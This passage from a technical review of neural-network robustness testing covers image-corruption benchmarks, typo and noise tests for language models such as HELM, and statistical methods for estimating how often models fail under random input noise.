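| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness had barely changed between the two and that most of the improvement came from better accuracy. The relative score somewhat penalises accurate models because their error rates have more room to rise. If a corruption made every image unrecognisable, both networks would have an error rate of 100%, yet ResNet-50's relative corruption error would be 135%. The later networks are better evidence that robustness can improve separately from accuracy. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer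 on corrupted ones.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures consistency by showing a network a sequence of more than 30 slightly different versions of a photograph and counting how often its answer changes. When the image gradually changed size, the network ResNet-18 gave a different answer in 15.6% of the steps from one frame to the next. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to the network VGG-19 made it more accurate on corrupted images but less consistent.

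### Synthetic corruptions and natural changes

Developers want to know whether a model with a good ImageNet-C score will also do well on new, unaltered photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models under 213 test conditions. Seven of the test sets contained unaltered images that differed from the original ImageNet test set in other ways. Researchers built one of these, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. Models score lower on it than on the original test set, even though people find the two about equally easy.

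A more accurate model usually does better on any test set, so Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a trend to 78 models with no special robustness training, which predicts a model's score on the new test set from its score on the old one. They then defined

effective robustness = actual score on the new test set − score predicted from the old one

EfficientNet-L2, a Google network trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. The trend predicted a loss of 8.6 points, so the network's effective robustness was 1.1 points. This was among the best results on that test set, and few methods other than training on much more data achieved similar results.

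Among the models with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounted for about 6% of the variation in the other. Some models did much better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on the new photographs in ImageNetV2.

This is strong evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a measure of general robustness, but weaker evidence about the conditions the corruptions imitate. A model could cope better with real fog without improving on ImageNetV2, because ImageNetV2 is not a collection of foggy or blurred photographs. Taori and colleagues also found that some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on natural distribution shifts better than others, but training on those two produced little effective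 robustness.

Hendrycks and a larger group of colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in the same year. They collected paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects in a test set, ImageNet-R, and found that training on heavily distorted images helped models classify them. Taori and colleagues analysed this test set and confirmed an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the new method combined with an older one. The benefit of synthetic training therefore depends on the natural change being tested. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) similarly found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others.

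### When training resembles the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Researchers mostly removed those corruptions from their training methods. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution is too weak. One popular method lays several shifted copies of an image over each other. The result looks much like motion blur, so the network is in effect trained on motion blur even though the method uses no blur filter.

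To measure the resemblance, they ran altered images through an image network and recorded how each alteration changed the network's internal representation. They then measured the distance between a test corruption and the most similar alteration among 100,000 samples from the training method. They used the closest sample instead of the average because networks can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, a network still handled a kind of noise well when only a tiny share of its training images contained it. Across 512 training methods, smaller distances went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

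Mintun and colleagues then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training would find the old and new sets about equally hard:

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
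| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps most of its advantage over standard training, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it. Patch Gaussian adds random noise to square patches of the training images, so it closely resembles the noise corruptions in the benchmark and little else. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent decline, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions are simply harder.

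Even these results depend on which corruptions are tested. Without two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost level with standard training. Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain why Taori's group and Hendrycks's group disagreed, since the two groups used different synthetic and natural images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on natural images.

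### Fourteen kinds of noise for text

For text, Moradi and Samwald's *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* was an early attempt at similar breadth. They tested four language models from 2018 and 2019 on five tasks: classifying questions, judging film reviews, finding names, rating the similarity of sentences and answering questions. They made seven kinds of change to letters (insertion, deletion, replacement with a keyboard neighbour, swapping, repetition, common misspellings and changes of case). They also made seven kinds of change to words, including repeating a word, replacing it with a synonym and altering the word order.

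Changing at most one word per text already lowered scores considerably. Averaged over the seven letter changes, the drops were:

| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 15.8 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 8.8 |
| Judging film reviews | 17.4 | 18.4 | 17.0 | 11.2 |
| Finding names | 12.2 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Rating similarity | 9.8 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 9.2 |
| Answering questions | 12.2 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 |

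ELMo had the lowest score on clean text in every task, but noise lowered its scores the least. In question classification, it scored 84.8 on clean text, compared with 93.1 for RoBERTa, but 80.4 with an inserted letter, compared with 79.2 for RoBERTa. Moradi and Samwald suggest that the likely reason is that ELMo builds its representation of a word from the individual letters.

More changes did surprisingly little further harm. RoBERTa's accuracy in question classification fell by 17.1 points with one change and 18.9 with up to four. If each of four changes had independently spoiled the same share of the remaining right answers, the drop would have been about 52 points. The same fragile questions may fail whichever word changes, or many texts may have received fewer than four changes.

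Common misspellings from a Wikipedia list lowered scores the most. With them, RoBERTa scored 60.5 in question classification, compared with 76.3 to 80.8 for the other letter changes. An average over seven kinds of noise hides a difference this large, just as the mCE hides differences between fog and blur.

Moradi and Samwald also asked 20 people whether the altered texts still made sense. For the letter changes and three mild word changes, 94% of the samples kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and altered word order, 39% still fitted the original answer, 12% needed a new one, and 49% no longer meant anything. The manual check described earlier covered three of these four changes, but not word order. The low scores under altered word order, such as ELMo's 62.9 in question classification, may therefore be based on many questions that nobody could answer.

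### HELM and the worst of several versions

Stanford's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) made noise a routine part of testing large language models. It measured robustness alongside accuracy, bias and other properties on nearly all of its main tasks.

Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations* describes the noise used in its benchmark. The typo rule replaces random letters with directly neighbouring keys, so it produces only substitutions, one of Damerau's four error types. The standard robustness test, called the "mild mix", doesn't use this rule. It puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "she is", gives each word that has a listed misspelling a 10% chance of being misspelled, and replaces every space with zero to three spaces. The change to spacing may not be mild. If the four numbers of spaces are equally likely, a quarter of all spaces disappear, which would run words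 together in about five places in a 20-word question.

How HELM combines results matters as much as the noise it adds. According to the paper, the robustness score is the model's worst performance across the altered versions of each question. The documentation describes the individual changes but not how to combine the results, so this description relies on the paper. HELM uses a small set of versions fixed in advance, because searching for the most harmful change would need too many queries to each model.

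Such a score is no longer an average. As with the ten random typos earlier, 95% accuracy on each of ten independent versions becomes 60% on all ten together. The score also rewards a different kind of model. Suppose model P has a 95% chance of being right on any version of any question. Model Q is right on every version of 90% of the questions and wrong on every version of the rest:

| Score | Model P | Model Q |
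|---|---|---|
| Average over versions | 95% | 90% |
| Worst of 2 versions | 90.25% | 90% |
| Worst of 10 versions | 60% | 90% |

P makes half as many mistakes, but Q looks far more robust with ten versions. Both descriptions are correct. A company needs the average to predict how many customers will get a wrong answer, and the second score to find out how many questions the model answers reliably.

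A worst-case score can differ from the average even with only two versions of each question. If a test counts a question only when the model gets both the original and one altered version right, the score is A(0) − b, because answers that the noise breaks lower it and answers that the noise repairs don't raise it. Changes like Tran's confusable words repair about as many answers as they break, so noised accuracy stays level while the worst-of-two score falls.

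For two tasks, HELM also changes the meaning of a question so that the right answer changes, which most noise studies don't do. In one example, a question about whether a film is the last in its series is changed to ask whether it is the first of several, and the answer goes from no to yes. This test would detect a model that ignores its input, which a consistency test would miss.

Some later tools score robustness differently from HELM. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a software library that measures how much performance changes when the tester adds typos. For open-ended text, it instead measures how much the wording of the output changes. The library's "robustness" figures therefore measure something different from HELM's, even for the same model and typos.

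Ackerman and colleagues propose yet another measure, Cohen's h, to avoid the problems of the relative drop described earlier. For an original score p and an average score q on the altered versions, it is

h = 2 × arcsin(√p) − 2 × arcsin(√q)

A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 1.57 and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −1.57, so gains and losses count equally. It also works when the original score is zero. The disadvantage is that few readers know what 1.57 means, whereas most understand a drop of 70 points.

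### Frozen noise or fresh noise

Benchmark designers can fix the noise by publishing the altered inputs as files, or they can publish a program that draws new noise for each run. Hendrycks and Dietterich published files, so all models are tested on identical images, and a difference between two scores can't arise because one model got easier noise. Anyone can also repeat the test years later.

The ImageNet-C images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so those with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory and warned that this can change the results, especially for fine-grained noise. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure, and it took its AlexNet error rates from another group's paper. Small differences between published mCE scores may therefore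 come from the procedure rather than the models.

The larger risk with frozen noise is overfitting. Developers who repeatedly test on the same files tend to keep whatever happens to work on them, and published files can end up in training data. Fresh noise removes the advantage of having tuned or trained on particular noisy files, but it makes scores vary from run to run. New random seeds barely change the averages on a test as large as Lee and Lee's, which has 35,030 questions, but a score on 100 questions would vary much more and would need a confidence interval.

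Drawing new noise doesn't prevent overfitting to the type of noise, however. Patch Gaussian did well on ImageNet-C because it trains models on similar noise, and it would have done just as well on newly drawn noise of the same types. Its weakness showed only on unfamiliar types. Mintun and colleagues therefore recommend withholding some types of corruption from developers until the final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for use during development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15 for this purpose.

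A practical compromise is to publish the program and record the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. Others can then reproduce the exact noise, and a new seed gives a fresh test. The types of noise still need replacing from time to time.

### A catalogue of named changes

People who test text models have had no equivalent of ImageNet-C's fixed list of corruptions. In October 2026, Tran, a researcher at IBM, released perturber, a free program with a catalogue of 68 named changes in 11 families, ranging from dropped apostrophes and doubled spaces to paraphrases. The program takes a text, the name of a change, its settings and a seed, and returns the altered text. It does not run tests or calculate scores.

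The catalogue has separate entries for errors that other studies group together as typos. One entry, "typos", makes errors in individual letters. Another, "realistic_typos", imitates a wider range of human mistakes, including common misspellings, phonetic slips and missed spaces. Joining two words, splitting a word and confusing "their" with "there" each have their own entry. The same entry, settings and seed produce exactly the same text, whether the program runs locally or over a network, except for sixteen changes that rely on a language model and can differ between runs. An optional add-on reproduces ten changes from Brittlebench for comparison.

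If the tester doesn't choose a seed, the program uses zero. This makes results easy to repeat, but everyone who keeps the default and starts from the same questions will test on the same noise.

The catalogue solves only part of the comparison problem. Tran deliberately leaves the choice of changes to each tester, so two studies can still combine different entries or use different rates. The order of the changes also affects the result. Capitalising the words of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", while joining first gives "Helloworld". To make two scores comparable, testers would need to publish the full list of changes with settings, order and seed, and state which parts of the prompt they altered. It is also too early to tell whether other researchers will adopt the program.

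### Standards and law

The international ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, a standard from 2023, is about formal methods, which try to prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input within stated limits. Neither part prescribes a noise distribution, and formal proofs do not need one because they apply to every input within the limits, regardless of its probability. ISO and IEC have also been working on a third part, on statistical methods, where rules for random-noise tests would fit best.

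Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". This covers errors in the system's environment, including those that arise from its interaction with people, so misspelled input plausibly falls under it. A separate paragraph requires protection against inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes. The Article sets no noise distribution, error rate or pass mark for either requirement, but it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

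The Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Unless a more detailed standard specifies the noise by then, providers will have to choose it themselves. Two providers could both report results at a "10% typo rate" but use generators as different as MulTypo and a naive one, and the Article contains no requirement that would make their results comparable.

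## Estimating how often a model fails under noise, 2018 to 2026

Two testers who use the same questions, generator and noise rate will get slightly different scores if their random seeds differ. A test covers only a sample of the possible inputs and noise changes. For ordinary failure rates, standard statistical methods can estimate how far the measured score may be from the true one. Failures that occur once in a million draws need other methods, and researchers have proposed several since 2018.

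### More inputs or more draws

Testing each input with one random change gives an unbiased estimate of noised accuracy, A(N), meaning that the estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test. If an input has a per-input robustness q(x) of 0.95, a single draw scores 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 0.95. Averaging these expected scores over the data distribution gives A(N).

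If a tester uses n inputs and makes m independent draws for each, the variance of the estimate is

V / n + S / (n × m)

where V is the variance of q(x) across inputs and S is the average of q(x) × (1 − q(x)). V comes from the choice of inputs and S from the randomness of the noise. More draws reduce only the part that contains S. The two always add up to A(N) × (1 − A(N)), so noised accuracy fixes their sum but not how it divides.

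The two imaginary test sets from earlier, both with a noised accuracy of 95%, are the extreme cases. If 5% of the possible typos in every sentence make the model fail, V is zero, and drawing ten typos per sentence gives as precise an estimate as drawing one typo for each of ten times as many sentences. If the model instead fails on 5% of the sentences whatever the typo, S is zero, and extra draws per sentence don't make the estimate any more precise.

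Real test sets are somewhere in between. Suppose a model always gets 70% of the inputs right under noise, never gets 10% right, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. Its noised accuracy is 80%, V is 0.11 and S is 0.05. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, then depends on the design of the test:

| Inputs | Draws per input | Model runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
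| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.26 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.07 points |
| 1,000 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.05 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.40 points |

For a fixed number of model runs, no design is better than one noise draw on each of as many inputs as possible. More draws per input make sense when new inputs are expensive, for example because an expert has to write and label them. If a new input costs k times as much as a model run, the best number of draws per input is √(k × S / V), which is about seven for k = 100 and the values above.

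Two draws per input are enough to estimate V and S. The chance that the model is right on both draws is the average of q(x)², and V is that average minus A(N)². In the example, the model would be right on both draws for 75% of the inputs, so V = 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11.

Repeating the test on the same questions with a new seed shows only the variation due to noise. Lee and Lee's averages barely changed with new seeds, but they could change more with a different set of 35,030 questions, because the standard error from the choice of questions can be as large as 0.27 points. Their altered questions also aren't independent, because each original question appears in 25 versions. A confidence interval that treated these versions as independent could be up to five times too narrow.

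### Comparing clean and noised scores

To measure the drop in score caused by noise, a tester should run the model on clean and noisy versions of the same questions and compare the two scores on each question. Hard questions lower both scores, so most of the variation between questions cancels out.

Let b again be the share of right answers that the noise breaks and r the share of wrong ones that it repairs. With one draw per question, the drop is b − r, and its standard error is

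√((b + r − (b − r)²) / n)

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 clean questions and 77% on noisy versions of them, because noise turns 5% of its answers from right to wrong (b) and 2% from wrong to right (r). The standard error of the drop is 0.83 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 4.6 points. If the clean and noisy scores came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the standard error would be 1.84 points and the interval would run from −0.6 to 6.6, so the tester could not conclude that the noise lowered the score. Separate sets would need almost five times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison.

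Published tables often give only the two totals, which are not enough to calculate the paired interval. Readers can calculate it if the tables also report b and r. The same method works for comparing two models, as long as both receive identical noisy text.

Variation in a language model's answers from run to run adds to b and r, so the interval already allows for it. But this variation makes it unclear which answers changed because of the noise. Running the clean questions twice shows how many answers would have changed without the noise.

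### How large a test needs to be

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the model's true accuracy. To be within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent results. For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.0002, or about 18,400. Halving the error to half a point takes four times as many, about 73,800.

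The guarantee is conservative because it must hold for the least favourable accuracy and every sample size. The usual bell-curve approximation requires about 9,600 results if accuracy is near 50%, and about 1,800 if it is near 95%. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the approximate interval extends 7.8 points either way.

If the aim is to estimate noised accuracy, "independent" means one draw on each of 18,400 different inputs. To estimate q(x) for a single input, the tester needs 18,400 draws on that input. Spreading 18,400 draws over 100 questions would measure the model's performance on those questions very accurately, but its performance on other questions poorly.

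When a test finds no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n draws is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 draws without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free draws.

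Measuring a rare failure rate takes even more draws than ruling one out. To estimate a failure rate p with a standard error of 10% of p, a tester needs about 100/p draws, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

A narrow interval around an estimated failure rate applies only to the noise the tester chose. If two typo generators give a model different scores, drawing more samples won't remove the difference. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately cautious estimate of risk for cases where the noise distribution is unknown.

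### Failures too rare to sample

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multilevel splitting to neural networks. This method, which dates back to 1951 work on particle transmission, replaces one rare event with a chain of fairly common ones.

The method needs a number s that measures how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, s can be the network's score for the strongest rival answer minus its score for the original answer. It is negative as long as the original answer wins, and a value of zero or more counts as a failure. The procedure for one input, with the main settings that Webb and colleagues used, is:

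1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the input and calculate s for each.
2. Find the level of s that only the worst 10% of the copies reach. The probability of reaching it is then about 0.1.
3. Discard the other 90%, and refill the set to 10,000 by duplicating the survivors at random.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take s back below the level or leave the permitted range of noise. The duplicates spread out and become a fresh sample of changes that are at least this harmful. (If some changes are more probable than others, the rule for accepting steps also takes that into account.)
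5. Return to step 2 with the new copies, and continue until the level reaches zero. Then multiply the shares from all the rounds.

If five rounds each keep 10% of the copies, and 30% of the copies in the sixth are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million, even though no single round involved an event rarer than one in ten.

If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero and the program would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure rate of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

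They tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had defined 500 regions of input with a forbidden output for each, and formal verification had established that 172 contained a failure and 328 did not. Splitting found failures in all 172 and returned an estimate of zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per region missed the failures in eight of the 172. A typical run of splitting took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

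On image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find them. Rarer failures had no independent estimate for comparison, but the estimates varied less as the number of steps per copy increased, as they should if the method works.

The failure rate can also reveal changes that a pass-or-fail test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a classifier of handwritten digits as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures under random changes of up to 0.2 became rarer as training went on. Under changes of up to 0.3, failures became rarer at first but more common again after about 20 passes through the training data. The formal method used for comparison ran out of memory at both 0.2 and 0.3.

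A result of zero does not prove that no failure exists, and Webb and colleagues recommend other methods for actively searching for failures. The method is also hard to apply to large language models because, at the settings above, each round takes about 10 million runs. That is easy for a network with six inputs but far too many for a large language model. (In the car test, settings that needed much less computation worked nearly as well.) Typos are also difficult for the method. A step could replace one typo with another, but if a single typo reverses the answer while similar ones barely change s, there is no series of levels leading up to the failure, and splitting would have little advantage over plain sampling.

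### Between the average and the worst case

A tester may care about uncommon failures without wanting a score that a single bad typo can reduce to zero. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a sliding scale between the two extremes. For each input, their measure is

(average of loss^k)^(1/k)

where the loss measures how wrong the model is under one random change, and the average is over all changes. At k = 1 this is the ordinary average. As k grows, large losses count for more, and the result approaches the largest loss that has any probability of occurring.

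If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the measure is the failure rate to the power 1/k. For a sentence on which one typo in 20 causes a failure, it is 5% at k = 1, 22% at k = 2 and 74% at k = 10, and it approaches 100% as k increases. Only the k = 1 figure is the share of typos that cause a failure, and there is no obvious reason to prefer k = 2 to k = 10. Robey and colleagues make this objection and add that the measure cannot be calculated efficiently during training.

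Their alternative uses a tolerance that has a direct meaning. An input counts as robust if the model answers correctly under all but a share ρ of the random changes, that is, if q(x) is at least 1 − ρ. The score is the share of inputs that meet this condition. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested each image with 100 random changes of up to about 3% of the range per pixel value:

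| Training | Clean accuracy | Average over random changes | Right on at least 90% of changes | At least 95% | At least 99% | After a search for a harmful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 84.2% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

Ordinary training beats adversarial training by seven points in average accuracy under random changes, but trails it by three points when an image counts only if the network is right on at least 99% of the changes. The average does not show that, after ordinary training, the network fails occasionally on many images. Robey and colleagues' own method scores best on every measure that uses random changes and worst against a deliberate search for harmful ones. A network can therefore be right on at least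 99% of random changes to most images, even though nearly all of those images have a harmful change close by.

They also show why requiring a model to be robust can reduce accuracy so little when a small share of failures is allowed. In a simple problem with two classes, each following a bell curve in d dimensions, suppose the model must answer correctly under all but a share ρ of changes to the input. For any ρ above zero, the resulting loss of accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If the model must answer correctly under every change, the loss does not shrink. This happens because of the same geometry that makes linear classifiers so tolerant of random noise.

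This score needs many draws per input, because the tester has to decide whether each input meets a threshold. With 100 draws, an input passes the 99% condition if the model fails on it at most once. An input with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time. A tester needs 299 draws without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a particular input meets the condition. Unlike HELM's worst-of-several score, this score becomes more accurate with more draws.

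### Estimates from a flat boundary

Han and colleagues avoid most of the sampling by assuming that the model is nearly linear close to the input. For a classifier with two possible answers, let g(x) be the score of the predicted answer minus the score of the other one, and let ‖∇g(x)‖ be how fast this margin changes in its steepest direction. If the boundary is flat, it is at a distance of g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖. The probability that the answer survives Gaussian noise of size σ is then

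Φ(g(x) / (σ × ‖∇g(x)‖))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. This is the rule that Ford and colleagues used to get from an error rate to a distance, applied in the opposite direction. An input whose boundary is 2σ away keeps its answer under about 97.7% of the noise.

With ten possible answers, there are nine boundaries. Han and colleagues use a joint bell curve that accounts for the angles between the boundaries, because adding up the chances of crossing each one would count a noisy copy twice if it crossed two.

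The method has two versions. The Taylor estimator measures the margin and its slope at the input itself. The MMSE estimator averages both over a few noisy copies of the input, so it fits the model better across the range of the noise. In tests on a network for CIFAR-10 photographs, the MMSE estimator was closest to the result of plain sampling, and the Taylor estimator was slightly worse. Both became less accurate as the noise increased, because the flat approximation holds only near the input. They were accurate over a wider range for networks trained to have gentler slopes. The network's confidence score, which requires no extra computation, was a poor substitute.

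The saving in time is large. These are the times for 50 photographs:

| Method | Noisy copies per photograph | Time on an ordinary processor | Time on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10,000 | 1 h 41 min | 20 min |
| MMSE estimator | 5 | 41 s | 6 s |
| Taylor estimator | none | 8 s | 2 s |

(Han and colleagues' text gives speed-ups of only 17 and 35 times, which don't match these figures.)

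The estimators were compared with plain sampling. With 10,000 draws, plain sampling has a standard error of up to half a percentage point and would usually find no failures if the true rate were one in 100,000, so it is unclear whether the estimators are accurate for rare failures. Their theoretical error bound doesn't resolve this, because it can't be correct for three or more answers. The bound multiplies one curvature term for each boundary, so a single flat boundary would make the predicted error zero even if another boundary were strongly curved.

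The estimators are most useful for finding fragile inputs in a large data set. Photographs with low robustness tended to have dull colours and an object that blended into the background, and the network was noticeably more robust for frogs than for airplanes. Like the other results based on flat boundaries, the method doesn't apply directly to typos.

### Fitting a bell curve to the model's confidence

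RoMA estimates a model's probability of failure from its confidence scores alone. Its developers first used it on image classifiers, and Levy, Ashrov and Katz applied it to text in *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025). The program makes many random changes to an input and records the model's confidence in the strongest rival to its original answer. It then uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a bell curve. If they don't, it applies a Box–Cox transformation, which often makes skewed data bell-shaped, and checks again. Finally, it calculates the probability of failure from the tail of the curve.

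A fitted normal curve can be used to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly. Suppose the model's confidence in the rival answer averages 20% with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the answer changes when that confidence passes 50%. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so the curve gives a failure rate of about three in ten million, perhaps from only 1,000 draws. But 1,000 draws contain almost no information about what happens that far out. The estimate assumes that the bell shape continues far beyond the data, and passing a normality test can't confirm this.

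Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with a formal method that calculates the exact failure rate of small networks. On the six networks for which the formal method finished within a day, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact rates. But all six networks had failure rates above 10%, where plain sampling with 10,000 draws would have been just as accurate. The comparison doesn't test RoMA in the tail, where its assumption matters.

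The language models were two versions of BERT, saved at different points in training, that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. When the program replaced words with similar ones, the confidence scores followed a bell curve for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other. The estimated robustness was 97.2% and 96.6%.

Levy and colleagues also tested typos, making 500 versions of each of 500 sentences with a wrong letter in each version. The scores weren't normally distributed, even after the transformation. This is probably because most wrong letters barely affect the score, while a few, in words such as "good" or "dull", change it a lot, so most scores cluster tightly and a few fall far away.

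They could check the typo results exactly, because a single wrong letter has few possibilities. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 such versions. They tried every replacement in all 1,821 test sentences:

| Version of BERT | Estimate from 500 sentences | Every replacement in 1,821 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Best-performing | 94.44% | 94.61% |
| Final | 93.94% | 93.84% |

The estimates were within 0.2 points of the exact scores. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that RoMA is still informative when its assumption fails. A simpler explanation is that an average over 250,000 random typos is accurate whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality would suggest this for a failure rate near 6%, so the result is better evidence for sampling than for RoMA.

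Trying every one-letter replacement removes the uncertainty from noise draws, leaving only the uncertainty from the choice of sentences. The same results also give the worst-case accuracy for one wrong letter. With two wrong letters, however, a 100-letter sentence has about three million versions.

### An upper limit on the average error

Levene and Harris give a high percentile of the error where most testers would give its average. Add Gaussian noise of size σ to the test inputs and calculate the mean squared error over the whole test set. Different noise would give a different result. A network is θ-robust at significance level α if θ is the smallest number for which

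P(mean squared error under noise ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α

They use α = 0.05, so θ is the 95th percentile of the test set's error over repeated draws of the noise. A lower θ means a more robust network. For classifiers, they replace the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted probabilities with the right answer.

They calculated θ for noise sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, where 1 equals the standard deviation of the input feature in question. Dividing θ by the error on clean data gives a robustness curve that starts near 1. They then fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used to describe growth:

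f(σ) = d + (a − d) × exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

Here d is the lower limit, a the upper limit, b the steepness, and c the noise size at which the curve rises fastest. The fit was very close for all five data sets, although a flexible S-shape fits most curves that rise smoothly and then level off.

Levene and Harris also rank the data sets with an index from 0 to 1, in which higher is supposed to mean more robust. The table gives the index together with two quantities from the fitted curves, for tests that added noise to every numerical value. The multiples in the fourth column follow from the published parameters:

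| Data set | Records used | Noise at which θ reaches twice the clean error | θ at σ = 1, as a multiple of the clean error | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 31 | 0.05 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates in 31 countries | 31 | 0.07 | 52 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 569 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 237 | above 1 | 1.9 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 0.15 | 29 | 0.17 |

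The index ranks the cancer-death network as the most robust, although its error doubles soonest and grows the most. This is because the index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the size of the increase. The ranking then depends on how late the error rises, so a network whose error is still climbing steeply at σ = 1 ranks high. The columns for doubling and for the final multiple are better guides to robustness.

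Even those can be unfair to the cancer-death network. Its only input is the calendar year, and noise with σ = 1 typically shifts the year by about nine. The correct death rate for the shifted year is different, so a network that has learned the trend perfectly would still be marked wrong. Label preservation is therefore a problem for numeric inputs as well as for spelling.

The interpretation of θ depends on whether all the inputs share the same noise. Levene and Harris's formula for the error adds a single random number ε to every input, but they describe adding separate noise to each value in their experiments. If one draw shifted all the inputs together, the test set's error would vary from draw to draw no matter how many inputs it had, and θ would stay above the average error.

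With separate noise for each input, the test set's error is an average of n independent parts, and its random variation shrinks as n grows. For all but small test sets,

θ ≈ μ + 1.645 × s / √n

where μ is the average error under the noise and s² is the variance that the noise causes in one input's error, averaged over the inputs. Suppose μ is 0.05 and s is 0.15. Then θ is about 0.094 for 31 inputs, 0.058 for 1,000 and 0.052 for 10,000. As the test set grows, θ approaches the ordinary average error, μ.

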